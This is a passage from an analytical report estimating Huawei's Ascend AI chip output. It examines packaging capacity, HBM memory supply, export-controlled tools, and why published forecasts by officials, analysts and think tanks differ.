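Past output gives a minimum for the number of packages Chinese plants can start. If they packaged all 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis expected for 2025, with a yield of 80 percent, they started about a million packages.

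An analyst has to convert starts into wafers to compare them with SJ Semiconductor's plans. A 910C has 1,330 mm² of logic, and eight HBM stacks of roughly 110 mm² each add 880 mm². With gaps between the parts, the interposer might measure 2,500 mm². The dies-per-wafer formula then gives about 15 interposers per wafer. The table generously assumes every Ascend needs an interposer this large.

| Case | Working packages | Starts at 80% yield | Interposer wafers a month |
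|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 output (SemiAnalysis) | 805,000 | 1.0 million | 5,600 |
| 2026 output, chips with HBM (Epoch AI) | 750,000 | 0.9 million | 5,200 |
| 2026 output, all Ascends (Epoch AI) | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 10,400 |
| SJ Semiconductor's planned addition | – | 2.9 million | 16,000 |

The Ascends with HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would need slightly fewer starts than the Ascends of 2025 did, so packaging capacity is unlikely to limit them unless rivals take much of it. The 750,000 950PRs are less certain, because they would almost double the number of starts. If their memory sits outside the interposer, as the unconfirmed picture of the chip suggests, they need a much smaller interposer or perhaps none. If the memory is a form of HBM, they would need the same packaging lines as the other Ascends.

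SJ Semiconductor's sales are consistent with a fast expansion. Its multi-chip packaging services brought in 1.69 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, an annual rate 72 percent above 2024. SemiAnalysis expected Ascend shipments to rise by 59 percent in 2025. The comparison is rough because SJ Semiconductor also began packaging phone processors in volume in May 2025, and because customers supplied more of the interposers themselves, which lowers revenue per package. Interposer supply could also limit output, since packaging can't start without interposers.

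The planned 16,000 wafers a month cover phone packages as well as Ascend chips, and Cambricon and other designers also need 2.5D packaging. JCET and Tongfu will need some of the same thinning and bonding tools to stack CXMT's memory. If packaging capacity ran out before HBM, Epoch AI's projections to 2028 would be upper bounds. The projections already include the 80 percent yield, so a lower yield would reduce them even if the plants had spare capacity.

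### Which tools China can import

China can still import most of the packaging equipment, which is another reason to expect enough capacity. Epoch AI lists the tools for hybrid bonding and whether export controls cover them. The last column adds whether an ordinary interposer package, like the 910C's, needs the same step.

| Step | Export-controlled | Needed for an ordinary interposer package |
|---|---|---|
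| Etching deep holes | Partly (Lam Research's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not) | Yes |
| Filling the holes with copper | Yes | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Limited restrictions | Yes |
| Sawing wafers into dies | No | Yes |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier | No | Usually |
| Bonding whole wafers together | No | No |
| Hybrid bonding of dies to a wafer | No | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | No | Yes |

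The strictest export control covers the step that makes the holes every silicon interposer needs. It evidently hasn't stopped production, since Chinese plants already make these packages in volume, and Patel and colleagues say that CXMT can buy leading equipment for this step from Japanese suppliers. They also play down the restrictions on the newest machines for stacking HBM, because older ones can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. But a slower machine makes fewer stacks a month, so a plant has to buy more machines to match the output of newer ones.

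Li names being placed on the US Entity List as one of SJ Semiconductor's risks. The company does so much of China's 2.5D packaging that a listing would affect most of the country's AI chip designers at once.

Toolmakers' sales offer a hint of how fast China is expanding. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of machines for hybrid bonding of dies to wafers. According to Epoch AI, China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. A share can rise because Chinese customers buy more or because others buy less:

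if total sales stayed the same, sales to China rose by 67 percent (45 ÷ 27 = 1.67)

if sales outside China stayed the same, sales to China rose by about 120 percent

if sales to China stayed the same, sales elsewhere fell by more than half

Besi's orders in the fourth quarter were a record €250 million, more than double the year before, which makes a collapse elsewhere unlikely. But that total is worldwide and includes machines for many ordinary kinds of assembly. Hybrid bonders are also weak evidence of Ascend output in 2026. Huawei is starting to stack logic in its phone processors, but Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend to use the technique until 2030. A Chinese customer could also have bought the bonders for memory. EV Group, an Austrian company whose machines bond whole wafers, is private and publishes no sales figures.

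### Larger packages

Later Ascends will be harder to package. Huawei plans to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970, but Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 one that is only 20 percent denser. If performance rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the logic area has to grow from about 800 mm² in the 950 to:

960: 800 × 2 = 1,600 mm²

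970: 800 × 4 ÷ 1.2 = about 2,700 mm²

Designs with more silicon have more parts to attach. The next table applies the 910C's success rate of 97.8 percent per part to other designs. Huawei hasn't published the 960DT's layout, so the four logic dies and two input-output dies are assumptions. The eight or twelve memory stacks follow from the chip's reported 288 GB of memory.

| Package | Parts to attach | Packaging yield |
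|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 8 | 84% |
| 910C | 10 | 80% |
| 960DT with eight stacks | 14 | 73% |
| 960DT with twelve stacks | 18 | 67% |

The Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would be enough for about 80,000 960DTs at a yield of 80 percent, but only 73,000 or 67,000 at the lower yields. To return to 80 percent with 14 parts, the plants would need to cut the failure rate per part from 2.2 to 1.6 percent. That seems achievable with a year or two of practice, though the simple model leaves out the effect of size, and large interposers are harder to make and bend more.

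Chen and Chen (2025) explain in *高端先进封装* that TSMC's yields also fell as its silicon interposers grew, which led it to develop versions that use organic wiring, or small pieces of silicon only where the connections are densest. SJ Semiconductor says it can produce both alternatives. A 960DT interposer of about 3,000 mm² would be well within what the industry can do, since TSMC's roadmap for 2026 includes packages of around 4,700 mm².

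Larger interposers also reduce the number of packages that can be made. About 11 interposers of 3,000 mm² fit on a wafer, compared with 15 for the 910C, so with its planned additional capacity SJ Semiconductor could start 2.1 million more packages a year instead of 2.9 million. That is still far more than Chinese memory makers could supply with memory in 2027. At the modelled wafer counts and yields, CXMT would make 6.2 million stacks that year, enough for about 780,000 packages with eight stacks each, even if Huawei received all of them.

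## How far apart the published estimates are

Analysts who use these inputs still reach very different totals. Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips to about a million, and those for 2026 range from 250,000 to "a few million". Some gaps come from differences in units and dates, and others are real disagreements.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, converts five estimates into a common unit. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's shipment counts for Huawei and its rivals. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* gives a forecast for all Chinese designers combined.

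| Year | Source and date | What the figure counts | Figure | Basis | Foreign dies and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | Capacity to produce Ascends | 200,000 or less | Official assessment | Not stated |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, September 2025 | 910Cs | About 300,000 | Implied by a reported plan | Not stated |
| 2025 | McGuire, December 2025 | 910Cs | 400,000, or 800,000 in a generous case | Assumed | Not separated |
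| 2025 | Bernstein, 2025 | 910Bs and 910Cs | 700,000 | Analyst's estimate | Not stated |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | All Ascends | 800,000 | Modelled | Both included |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | All Ascends | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | Modelled | Both included |
| 2025 | IDC, 2026 | AI chips shipped | About 812,000 | Market research | Not separated |
| 2025 | Nvidia, report to the US government | Not stated | About 1 million | Reported | Not stated |
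| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | Modelled | No foreign memory |
| 2026 | IFP, October 2025 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support | 275,000 | Calculated from SemiAnalysis's data | No foreign memory |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2025 | 910Cs | 600,000, plus 100,000 of a new chip | Company plan | Includes dies in stock |
| 2026 | The Substrate | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | About 610,000 | Implied by its stack count and yield | No foreign memory |
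| 2026 | McGuire, December 2025 | 910Cs and 950s in equal numbers | 1 million, or 2 million in a generous case | Assumed | Not separated |
| 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal*, cited by Epoch AI | Ascends shipped | 1.5 million | Company expectation | Not stated |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 | All Ascends | 1.5 million | Modelled | Both included |
| 2026 | DIGITIMES | High-end chips from all Chinese designers | 2.12 million | Analyst's forecast | Not stated |
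| 2026 | US officials, December 2025 | 910Cs that Huawei could make | "A few million" | Official assessment, leaked | Not stated |
| 2027 | McGuire, December 2025 | 950s | 2 million, or 4 million in a generous case | Assumed | Not separated |

The figure of one million attributed to Nvidia has no stated unit or method. It may be an estimate of capacity that leaves out the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues say Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 if it had enough HBM for all its logic dies. Their figures for SMIC's dies alone would support nearly 1.5 million, so it is unclear what the lower number leaves out. But the million attributed to Nvidia is only a quarter above their estimate of 805,000, and ordinary forecasting error could also explain that gap.

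### What Kessler's 200,000 could mean

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. He gave his figure at a House hearing on the bureau's budget on 12 June 2025. The subcommittee's chairman had asked how accurate reports on China's AI chip capacity were, according to Nimitz Tech's summary of the session, *Hearing 6-12-25* (2025). Kessler put Ascend capacity for the year at 200,000 chips or fewer and added that "most or all of that will be delivered to companies within China", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

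Two sources repeat the statement as a forecast for the whole country, although it gave an upper limit for one company. Nimitz Tech writes that Kessler expected China's production to reach 200,000 chips, and McGuire writes that the department said China would make 200,000.

If Kessler meant every Ascend that Huawei could finish in 2025, he was probably too low by a factor of four. But he may have meant only chips with logic dies from SMIC. Assuming they were all 910Cs, with an 80 percent packaging yield and 16 good dies per wafer:

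200,000 × 2 ÷ 0.80 = 500,000 dies

500,000 ÷ 16 ÷ 12 = about 2,600 wafers a month

That is 13 percent of the capacity CSIS reported for SMIC around the start of 2025, and 8 percent of the year's average if capacity grew steadily to SemiAnalysis's 45,000. Both shares are believable. TSMC's dies could have supplied the rest of Huawei's output. Huawei used about 2.46 million dies in 2024 and 2025, so if SMIC made 500,000 of them, TSMC made 1.96 million. That would have left about 940,000 of TSMC's 2.9 million dies for 2026, enough for six months at the 2025 rate. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's expectation that the stock would last until about June 2026.

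The setting also gives this reading some support. The chairman had asked about China's capacity, and the controls on chipmaking tools that Kessler was defending are meant to limit Chinese factories. His department knew about the TSMC dies, since the United States had blacklisted Sophgo in January.

On the other hand, Kessler spoke of Huawei's production capacity and did not say where the dies came from. Patel and colleagues treated the 200,000 figure as competing with their own estimate and called it "significantly off the mark". The two estimates would still disagree if both counted only SMIC's dies, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, five times as many as this reading of Kessler's figure allows.

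Kessler's figure must either include chips with foreign memory or ignore memory. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis projection that CXMT would make 40,000 HBM stacks in 2025, enough for only 5,000 910Cs. He could also have been referring only to the 910C, or using an assessment from early in the year.

The public record does not settle the question. Kessler testified again in July 2026, but his prepared statement (Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*) neither gave a new estimate of Huawei's output nor explained the earlier one.

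### The other estimates for 2025

Bloomberg's 300,000 covers only the 910C, so the comparable SemiAnalysis figure is 653,000, not 805,000. Bloomberg's total for all Ascends was probably higher. IFP measures output in units of Nvidia's B300, a newer and much faster chip than the H100. Its conversions imply that a 910C equals 0.2 of a B300 and a 910B equals 0.1. It gives Bloomberg's 2025 estimate as 95,000 B300-equivalents:

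300,000 910Cs × 0.2 = 60,000

remainder: 35,000, or 350,000 910Bs at 0.1 each

On that reading, Bloomberg's total was about 650,000 chips, a fifth below SemiAnalysis's. IFP does not show this step, so the number of 910Bs is an inference.

Estimates of 910C output in 2025 still differ. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double 910C production to 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. If SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 is right, 600,000 would instead be an 8 percent decrease. One of the two must be wrong about 2025, unless Bloomberg's figure covers only part of Huawei's production.

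Later evidence supports SemiAnalysis's forecast, at least for the total. IDC's count of 812,000 chips is within 1 percent of that forecast. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is also close, but it partly relies on SemiAnalysis's data, so IDC's count is the better check. However, IDC's count does not show how many of the chips were 910Cs, and if it includes Huawei's smaller chips for running models, the combined number of 910Bs and 910Cs was lower than 812,000.

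DIGITIMES seems to count differently from IDC. It expects Chinese designers to ship 2.123 million high-end chips in 2026, up 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million for 2025. Huawei's 812,000 would be 90 percent of DIGITIMES's total but only 49 percent of IDC's. DIGITIMES probably excludes many of the weaker products in IDC's count, and perhaps some of Huawei's.

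IFP estimates China's total output by multiplying Huawei's by 1.5, because Bernstein estimated that all the other Chinese designers together produced half as much as Huawei. In IDC's data, the others shipped 838,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei. According to The Decoder, Alibaba's T-Head accounted for 265,000 of these, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin for 116,000 each. With IDC's figures, the multiplier for the number of chips would be about 2. The multiplier for total computing speed could still be close to 1.5 if the other designers' chips are slower on average than Huawei's.

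### The Council on Foreign Relations scenario

In December 2025 McGuire described a generous case of 800,000 Huawei chips for that year as "double the highest public estimates", but SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, made from a supply of up to 1.5 million dies.

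McGuire's number of dies comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 chips, which contain about 1.46 million dies. His number of chips looks like SemiAnalysis's forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026. He may have applied the 2026 memory shortage to 2025, or used a different SemiAnalysis publication with a lower estimate.

The error makes his generous case much less generous than he says, but his argument survives. He assumed that all 800,000 chips would be 910Cs, while Epoch AI's estimate includes about 200,000 of the weaker 910B. In H100-equivalents:

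| Year | McGuire's main case | McGuire's generous case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 320,000 | 630,000 | 530,000 |
| 2026 | 650,000 | 1.3 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates lie between McGuire's two cases in both years. McGuire concluded that Huawei would make about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 even in the generous case, and Epoch AI puts the share at just under 4 percent. His main case is best treated as a low estimate, though he presents it as matching the high end of public estimates.

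McGuire's figures for 2027 are harder to defend as forecasts. If CXMT makes 6.2 million HBM stacks for chips finished that year, and Huawei gets 70 percent of them plus XMC's smaller output, Huawei would have about 5 million stacks. With an 80 percent packaging yield, that is enough for about a million of the 96 GB 950DTs. Even McGuire's main case of 2 million 950s would then need foreign HBM or slower memory for the other million. If Huawei used all its Chinese HBM in 960DTs, which take twelve 24 GB stacks each, it could make only about 330,000.

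### Why forecasts for 2026 went from a fall to a rise

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to 300,000 or fewer in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to rise to 1.5 million. The two nearly agree about Chinese HBM, and almost the whole difference comes from other kinds of memory:

| Memory | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 275,000 910Cs (midpoint) | 240,000 950DTs | −35,000 |
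| HBM left in the stockpile | None | 280,000 910Cs | +280,000 |
| HBM saved by smuggling in 2025 | None | 150,000 910Cs | +150,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | None | 80,000 950DTs | +80,000 |
| Slower memory | None | 750,000 950PRs | +750,000 |
| Total | 275,000 | 1,500,000 | +1,225,000 |

The change in how slower memory is treated accounts for about 60 percent of the difference. Patel and colleagues had ruled out such memory, so their forecast excluded chips like the 950PR.

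They also expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate leaves enough for 280,000 chips. The smuggling rows are less of a disagreement, because Patel and colleagues said that their forecast assumed no smuggling and that Huawei could make more Ascends if foreign HBM got in. Quoting 300,000 as their forecast of everything Huawei would make in 2026 leaves out that condition.

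IFP helps explain the range of 250,000 to 300,000. It gives SemiAnalysis's projection for CXMT as 2.2 million stacks, which the published article rounds to 2 million. At eight stacks per chip, 2.2 million stacks are enough for 275,000 910Cs, the midpoint of the range. The Substrate's much higher figure is based on 7 million stacks, and CXMT probably could not have made more than a fraction of them in time.

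Bloomberg's plan for 2026 looks like half of Epoch AI's estimate, but it can be reconciled in a similar way. The plan had 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip that was probably the 950DT. Neither uses slower memory. Adding Huawei's reported target for the 950PR gives:

600,000 + 100,000 + 750,000 = 1,450,000

Epoch AI estimates 750,000 chips with HBM, close to the 700,000 in the plan Bloomberg reported, but its estimate includes fewer 910Cs and more 950DTs. The plan probably left out the 950PR, because 750,000 of them would need 1.5 million logic dies even without packaging losses, nearly all of the 1.6 million in the plan.

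*The Wall Street Journal*'s 1.5 million matches Epoch AI's total, but the match is weaker support than it seems because half of Epoch AI's total is a reported Huawei target. If Huawei's plans were too optimistic, both figures would be too high. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market. If that means half of what Chinese designers ship, Huawei's minimum is 1.06 million chips, which is consistent with 1.5 million but doesn't confirm it. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei could have said this whether it was making 300,000 chips or 1.5 million.

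### The "few million" of December 2025

The highest figure for 2026 came from US officials, who thought Huawei would be capable of producing "a few million" 910Cs that year, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article quotes Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), which reported that President Trump had allowed H200 sales after concluding that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Bloomberg attributed this account to one person familiar with the deliberations.

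Six months earlier, Kessler had put capacity for 2025 at 200,000 or less. If "a few million" means three million, the government expected capacity to grow at least fifteenfold in a year. Three million finished 910Cs would require:

HBM: 3,000,000 × 8 ÷ 0.80 = 30 million stacks

logic: 3,000,000 × 2 ÷ 0.80 = 7.5 million dies

Huawei could not have obtained that much memory. Thirty million stacks is more than twice the entire Chinese stockpile and about 14 times what SemiAnalysis projected for CXMT in 2026. Beijing apparently saw the same problem. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington in trade talks to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

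SMIC might be able to make enough logic dies. At 16 good dies per wafer, 7.5 million dies take about 39,000 wafers a month, which is most of SMIC's advanced capacity. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every logic die. The officials' figure is therefore believable as an estimate of logic capacity, but not as a forecast of finished chips.

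Someone may also have confused chips with dies. Allowing for packaging losses, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would take about 3.75 million logic dies, which fits the description "a few million". The press accounts don't show which explanation is right.

The House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. The committee argued in its letter that it was "far from clear" China could make the 910C at scale, or at all, because TechInsights had found foreign parts in the chips it opened. The committee also mistakenly wrote that TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. These were dies, and each 910C needs two.

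### What each source knows and wants

Government officials probably have the best information, but they also have policies to defend. In one answer to Congress, Kessler gave a low estimate, which suggests that his export controls work, and warned that China is catching up, which supports his request for a larger budget. The officials behind the December figure may have had the same information, and their high estimate supported the decision to sell H200s.

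Huawei knows the true number but has reasons to overstate it, so that customers believe it can deliver, and to understate it, so that Washington sees no need for tighter controls. In a letter, the House Select Committee on China complains that Huawei promotes the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips. The letter also cites a Reuters story from June 2025 in which Huawei's chief executive said the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. Nvidia benefits if American officials think Huawei is strong.

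SemiAnalysis's article argues for stricter enforcement of the HBM controls, and its predicted fall in output supports that argument. Patel and colleagues also credit their own reporting with ending one smuggling route, which gives them a motive to believe it ended. But their high estimate for 2025 made it harder to argue that the controls were already working.

IFP, McGuire and the House committee all oppose selling advanced chips to China, and low estimates of Huawei's output support that position. None of them claims direct access to Huawei's production data. McGuire partly corrects for his position by testing a scenario he considers too high. IFP warns that most projections of Chinese production come from models of capacity, because every Huawei AI chip known to have been opened by October 2025 contained foreign dies and memory. That warning also supports IFP's position, but it was accurate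 when IFP made it.

Epoch AI doesn't sell chips, but it also lacks inside access. IDC and Bernstein sell research to companies and investors, who would eventually notice large errors. The public versions of their figures come with little explanation of method.

### How both sides used the figures in the H200 dispute

A high estimate of Huawei's output made the H200 look less dangerous to supporters of the sales. If China was about to have millions of comparable chips anyway, withholding Nvidia's would deny it little and leave the market to Huawei. According to Semafor, White House officials saw the sales as a way to slow Huawei and other Chinese firms, and thought the number of H200s would be too low to help Chinese companies challenge American cloud providers abroad. These aims are in tension, since a small number of chips would not take much business from Huawei either.

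David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had backed the policy as a way to bring American competition to Huawei's home market. Within days of the announcement, he said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, as Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports.

Opponents of H200 exports used low estimates to argue that the controls were working and that the exports would undo them. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any one year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so his scenario is easy to compare with each estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. The last row assumes that "a few million" means three million.

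| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Three million H200s compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | 220,000 | 14 times as much |
| McGuire's main case | 650,000 | 4.6 times |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | 3.4 times |
| McGuire's generous case | 1.3 million | 2.3 times |
| US officials | 2.4 million | 1.3 times |

Three million H200s would be more than a minor addition even by the officials' figure. McGuire's argument is stronger under some estimates than others, but none of them reverses it. The number of H200s matters more. McGuire assumed three million, and the administration had not announced that number as a limit.

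The two sides also disagree about whether American chips would displace Chinese ones. IFP, writing about an earlier proposal to sell the more powerful B30A, argues that they would not, because Huawei can't meet demand and would sell every chip it made even with competition from Nvidia. IFP adds that the Chinese government could protect Huawei's sales by keeping American chips out of sensitive sectors. The shortage that Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 supports the first part of this argument. The argument is less convincing over a longer period, because competition could lower Huawei's prices and leave it less money to expand.

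The estimates stayed in use after their assumptions had changed. In June 2026 David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much computing capacity as the United States that year (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). He took the figure from IFP's October 2025 range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The low end was SemiAnalysis's forecast, which included no 950PRs and no smuggled HBM. The high end came from counting Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies as 800,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents, or just over 3 percent of IFP's figure for American production. On that estimate the American lead would still be large, but Feith's percentage was probably too low.

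H200 sales have so far been much smaller than either side assumed. Feith said that China had received none by April 2026. In July Kessler confirmed the first shipments, which he described as very few. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), argues that even these pose a serious risk. By July the department had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion, according to Legis1, a political news service. At the $40,000 to $55,000 per card that IFP cites for 2025, those licences would cover about 180,000 to 250,000 H200s. If Nvidia delivered them all, they would add between a fifth and just over a quarter to the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

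## Which inputs drive the uncertainty

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 is the sum of four groups of chips, one for each source of memory. The quality of the evidence varies widely between groups, and their relative sizes depend on whether an analyst measures them by chip count, computing speed or memory bandwidth.

| Group | Chips | Share of chips | Share of computing speed | Share of bandwidth | Basis |
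|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PRs with slower memory | 750,000 | 50% | 43% | 31% | Reported company target |
| 910Cs with foreign HBM | 430,000 | 29% | 39% | 36% | Modelled, with 150,000 dependent on smuggling |
| 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% | 14% | 25% | Modelled |
| 950DTs with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% | Modelled, highly speculative |

Without the 950PR, the total would be 750,000, slightly below the 800,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The entire increase therefore comes from the one product whose volume Epoch AI took from a press report rather than modeling it.

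Huawei planned to ship that volume, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), a Reuters story from March. It had sent samples to customers in January, expected to start mass production in April and expected full shipments only in the second half of the year. If it shipped 100,000 chips by the end of June, it would have to ship about 108,000 a month for the rest of the year to meet the plan, compared with an average of about 67,000 a month for its whole Ascend line in 2025.

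RTHK also describes two versions of the chip. The ordinary one uses conventional DDR memory and costs about 50,000 yuan, which supports Epoch AI's view that the 950PR avoids HBM. A premium version with HBM costs about 70,000 yuan. If the plan for 750,000 includes premium chips, those chips compete with the 950DT for HBM. In the worst case, the premium version is the 950DT under another name, 320,000 chips are counted twice in the total, and the true figure is 1.18 million. This is unlikely, because by July Huawei was quoting at least 167,000 yuan for a 950DT.

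### One input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. Most of the ranges come from figures in other estimates, but those for smuggling and the 950PR are only illustrative.

| Input | Range tested | Total for 2026 | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks CXMT makes in time | None to 7 million | 1.26–2.45 million | 1.19 million |
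| 950PR output | Half the target to 20% above it | 1.13–1.65 million | 525,000 |
| Packaging yield of chips with HBM | 70–90% | 1.31–1.69 million | 380,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2025 | None to double | 1.35–1.65 million | 300,000 |
| Huawei's share of the foreign stockpile | 70–90% | 1.37–1.63 million | 260,000 |
| Date from which to subtract memory use | Start of 2024 instead of late 2024 | 1.31–1.50 million | 190,000 |
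| HBM smuggled in 2026 | None to double | 1.42–1.58 million | 160,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 50–100% | 1.43–1.57 million | 140,000 |
| Layers in each 950DT stack | 12 instead of 8 | 1.39–1.50 million | 110,000 |

The low end of the top row reflects Downing's finding in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. The high end uses The Substrate's 7 million stacks. With XMC's contribution included, Epoch AI's model gives Huawei the equivalent of 85 percent of CXMT's output:

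7,000,000 × 0.85 = 5.95 million stacks

5.95 million ÷ 4 × 0.80 = 1.19 million 950DTs, instead of 240,000

Dropping the two timing adjustments in Epoch AI's model has nearly the same effect. It raises the number of 950DTs from 240,000 to 960,000 and the Ascend total to 2.2 million. Much of the width of the range in the top row therefore comes from treating CXMT's year-end production rate as if it had held all year.

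A more reasonable upper limit is 1.8 million stacks, which comes from applying Wang and colleagues' yields to the wafers CXMT could have started in time. That is enough for about 306,000 950DTs and narrows the top row's range to about 310,000 chips. The 950PR then has the largest effect, followed by packaging yield.

Packaging yield ranks high because it affects every chip with HBM, wherever the memory comes from. It doesn't affect the 950PR estimate, since Huawei's target already counts finished chips.

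The foreign stockpile matters more when we measure output in computing speed instead of number of chips. Losing 190,000 910Cs reduces total computing speed as much as losing about 300,000 of the slower 950PRs.

### Whether logic dies would run short

If Huawei had enough HBM for 1.2 million 950DTs, it would also need many more logic dies. With the same 80 percent packaging yield for all the 950s:

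(750,000 + 1,190,000 + 80,000) × 2 ÷ 0.80 = 5.05 million dies

SMIC would need 8,400 wafers a month if each wafer yielded 50 good dies, or 14,500 if each yielded 29. The 910Cs would need another 3,300, for a total of 11,700 to 17,800. If SMIC averaged 40,000 advanced wafers a month over the relevant period, as figures from CSIS and SemiAnalysis suggest, Ascend would take 29 to 45 percent of them. Epoch AI's own mix would take 19 to 27 percent. Huawei could probably get enough logic wafers, but it would have to give up some phone processors or take wafers from its rivals.

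Tom's Hardware gives lower figures for SMIC, with capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 across all processes at 22 nm and below. That class is much wider than the 7 nm class SemiAnalysis counts. It also reports that SMIC wants to increase 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. If SMIC was still averaging 20,000 when it made the dies for 2026, using the 7 million stacks would take 59 to 89 percent of its advanced wafers. Huawei's phones could easily need another 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month. In most of that range, logic would run out before memory.

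Timing is also a problem, because SMIC's long production cycle meant it had to start the logic dies for 2026 chips by the end of April, before CXMT was making HBM in volume. Huawei would have had to order millions of dies for memory that did not yet exist. Otherwise, the extra HBM stacks would have had to wait for logic dies and go into chips in 2027. Huawei has stockpiled dies ahead of memory before, but those came from TSMC, so they did not take capacity away from its phones.

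Packaging capacity could run short too. Huawei would be making 1.7 million chips with HBM, which would require 2.1 million packaging starts at an 80 percent yield. Chinese plants probably handled about a million in 2025.

Even Epoch AI's total requires about 3.75 million dies, more than twice the 1.6 million in the plan Bloomberg reported. The gap disappears if the plan left out the 950PR, but Bloomberg's text in Gulf News gives 1.6 million as the total for the whole product line. If the figure does cover the whole line, and Huawei did not raise the plan later, the dies were enough for only 640,000 finished chips.

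### How errors combine

The nine shortfalls in the sensitivity table add up to about 1.5 million chips, which would leave Huawei with none. They can't all apply in full, because several rows subtract the same chips. For example, if CXMT makes no HBM in time, Huawei's share of CXMT's output no longer matters.

Small errors can also compound when the model multiplies inputs together. The number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM depends on wafers, DRAM die yield, stacking yield, Huawei's share and packaging yield. If all five are 10 percent lower than estimated, the number falls from 240,000 to about 142,000. If all five are 10 percent higher, it rises to about 387,000. Changing only one input by 10 percent moves the result by 24,000.

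Changing the main inputs together gives a better idea of the full range. In the low case, Huawei makes half its planned 950PRs, gets 70 percent of the stockpile, has a packaging yield of 70 percent and receives no smuggled memory, and CXMT doesn't start expanding its HBM production until July. In the high case, Huawei exceeds its 950PR target by 20 percent, gets 90 percent of the stockpile and has a packaging yield of 90 percent, CXMT makes 1.8 million stacks, and smuggling supplies as much memory as Epoch AI assumes.

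low: 375,000 + 36,000 + 114,000 = 525,000

high: 900,000 + 556,000 + 169,000 + 344,000 + 90,000 = about 2.06 million

The high total is four times the low one. Both are unlikely, since each requires every input to be wrong in the same direction. Some errors would also partly cancel. For example, if CXMT falls short, the price of HBM in China rises and smugglers have more reason to bring it in. But other errors reinforce each other, as when stricter enforcement by the United States and South Korea could reduce both smuggled memory and CXMT's access to tools.

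The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die, so if HBM runs short, Huawei can package more of the dies as 950PRs. Replacing all 240,000 950DTs that need Chinese HBM with 950PRs would reduce total memory bandwidth by about 15 percent but leave the number of chips and their computing speed unchanged. The sensitivity table assumes that Huawei would leave the dies for those 950DTs unused, so it may overstate how much the chip count depends on CXMT.

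Changing one input at a time can also miss an important input. SMIC's yield is not in the table because memory limits the HBM-based chips in Epoch AI's model, and a somewhat lower yield would not change the total. But if the yield fell far enough that logic dies became the limit, any further fall would reduce output in proportion. The 950PR would probably reach that point first, since its memory is easier to get.

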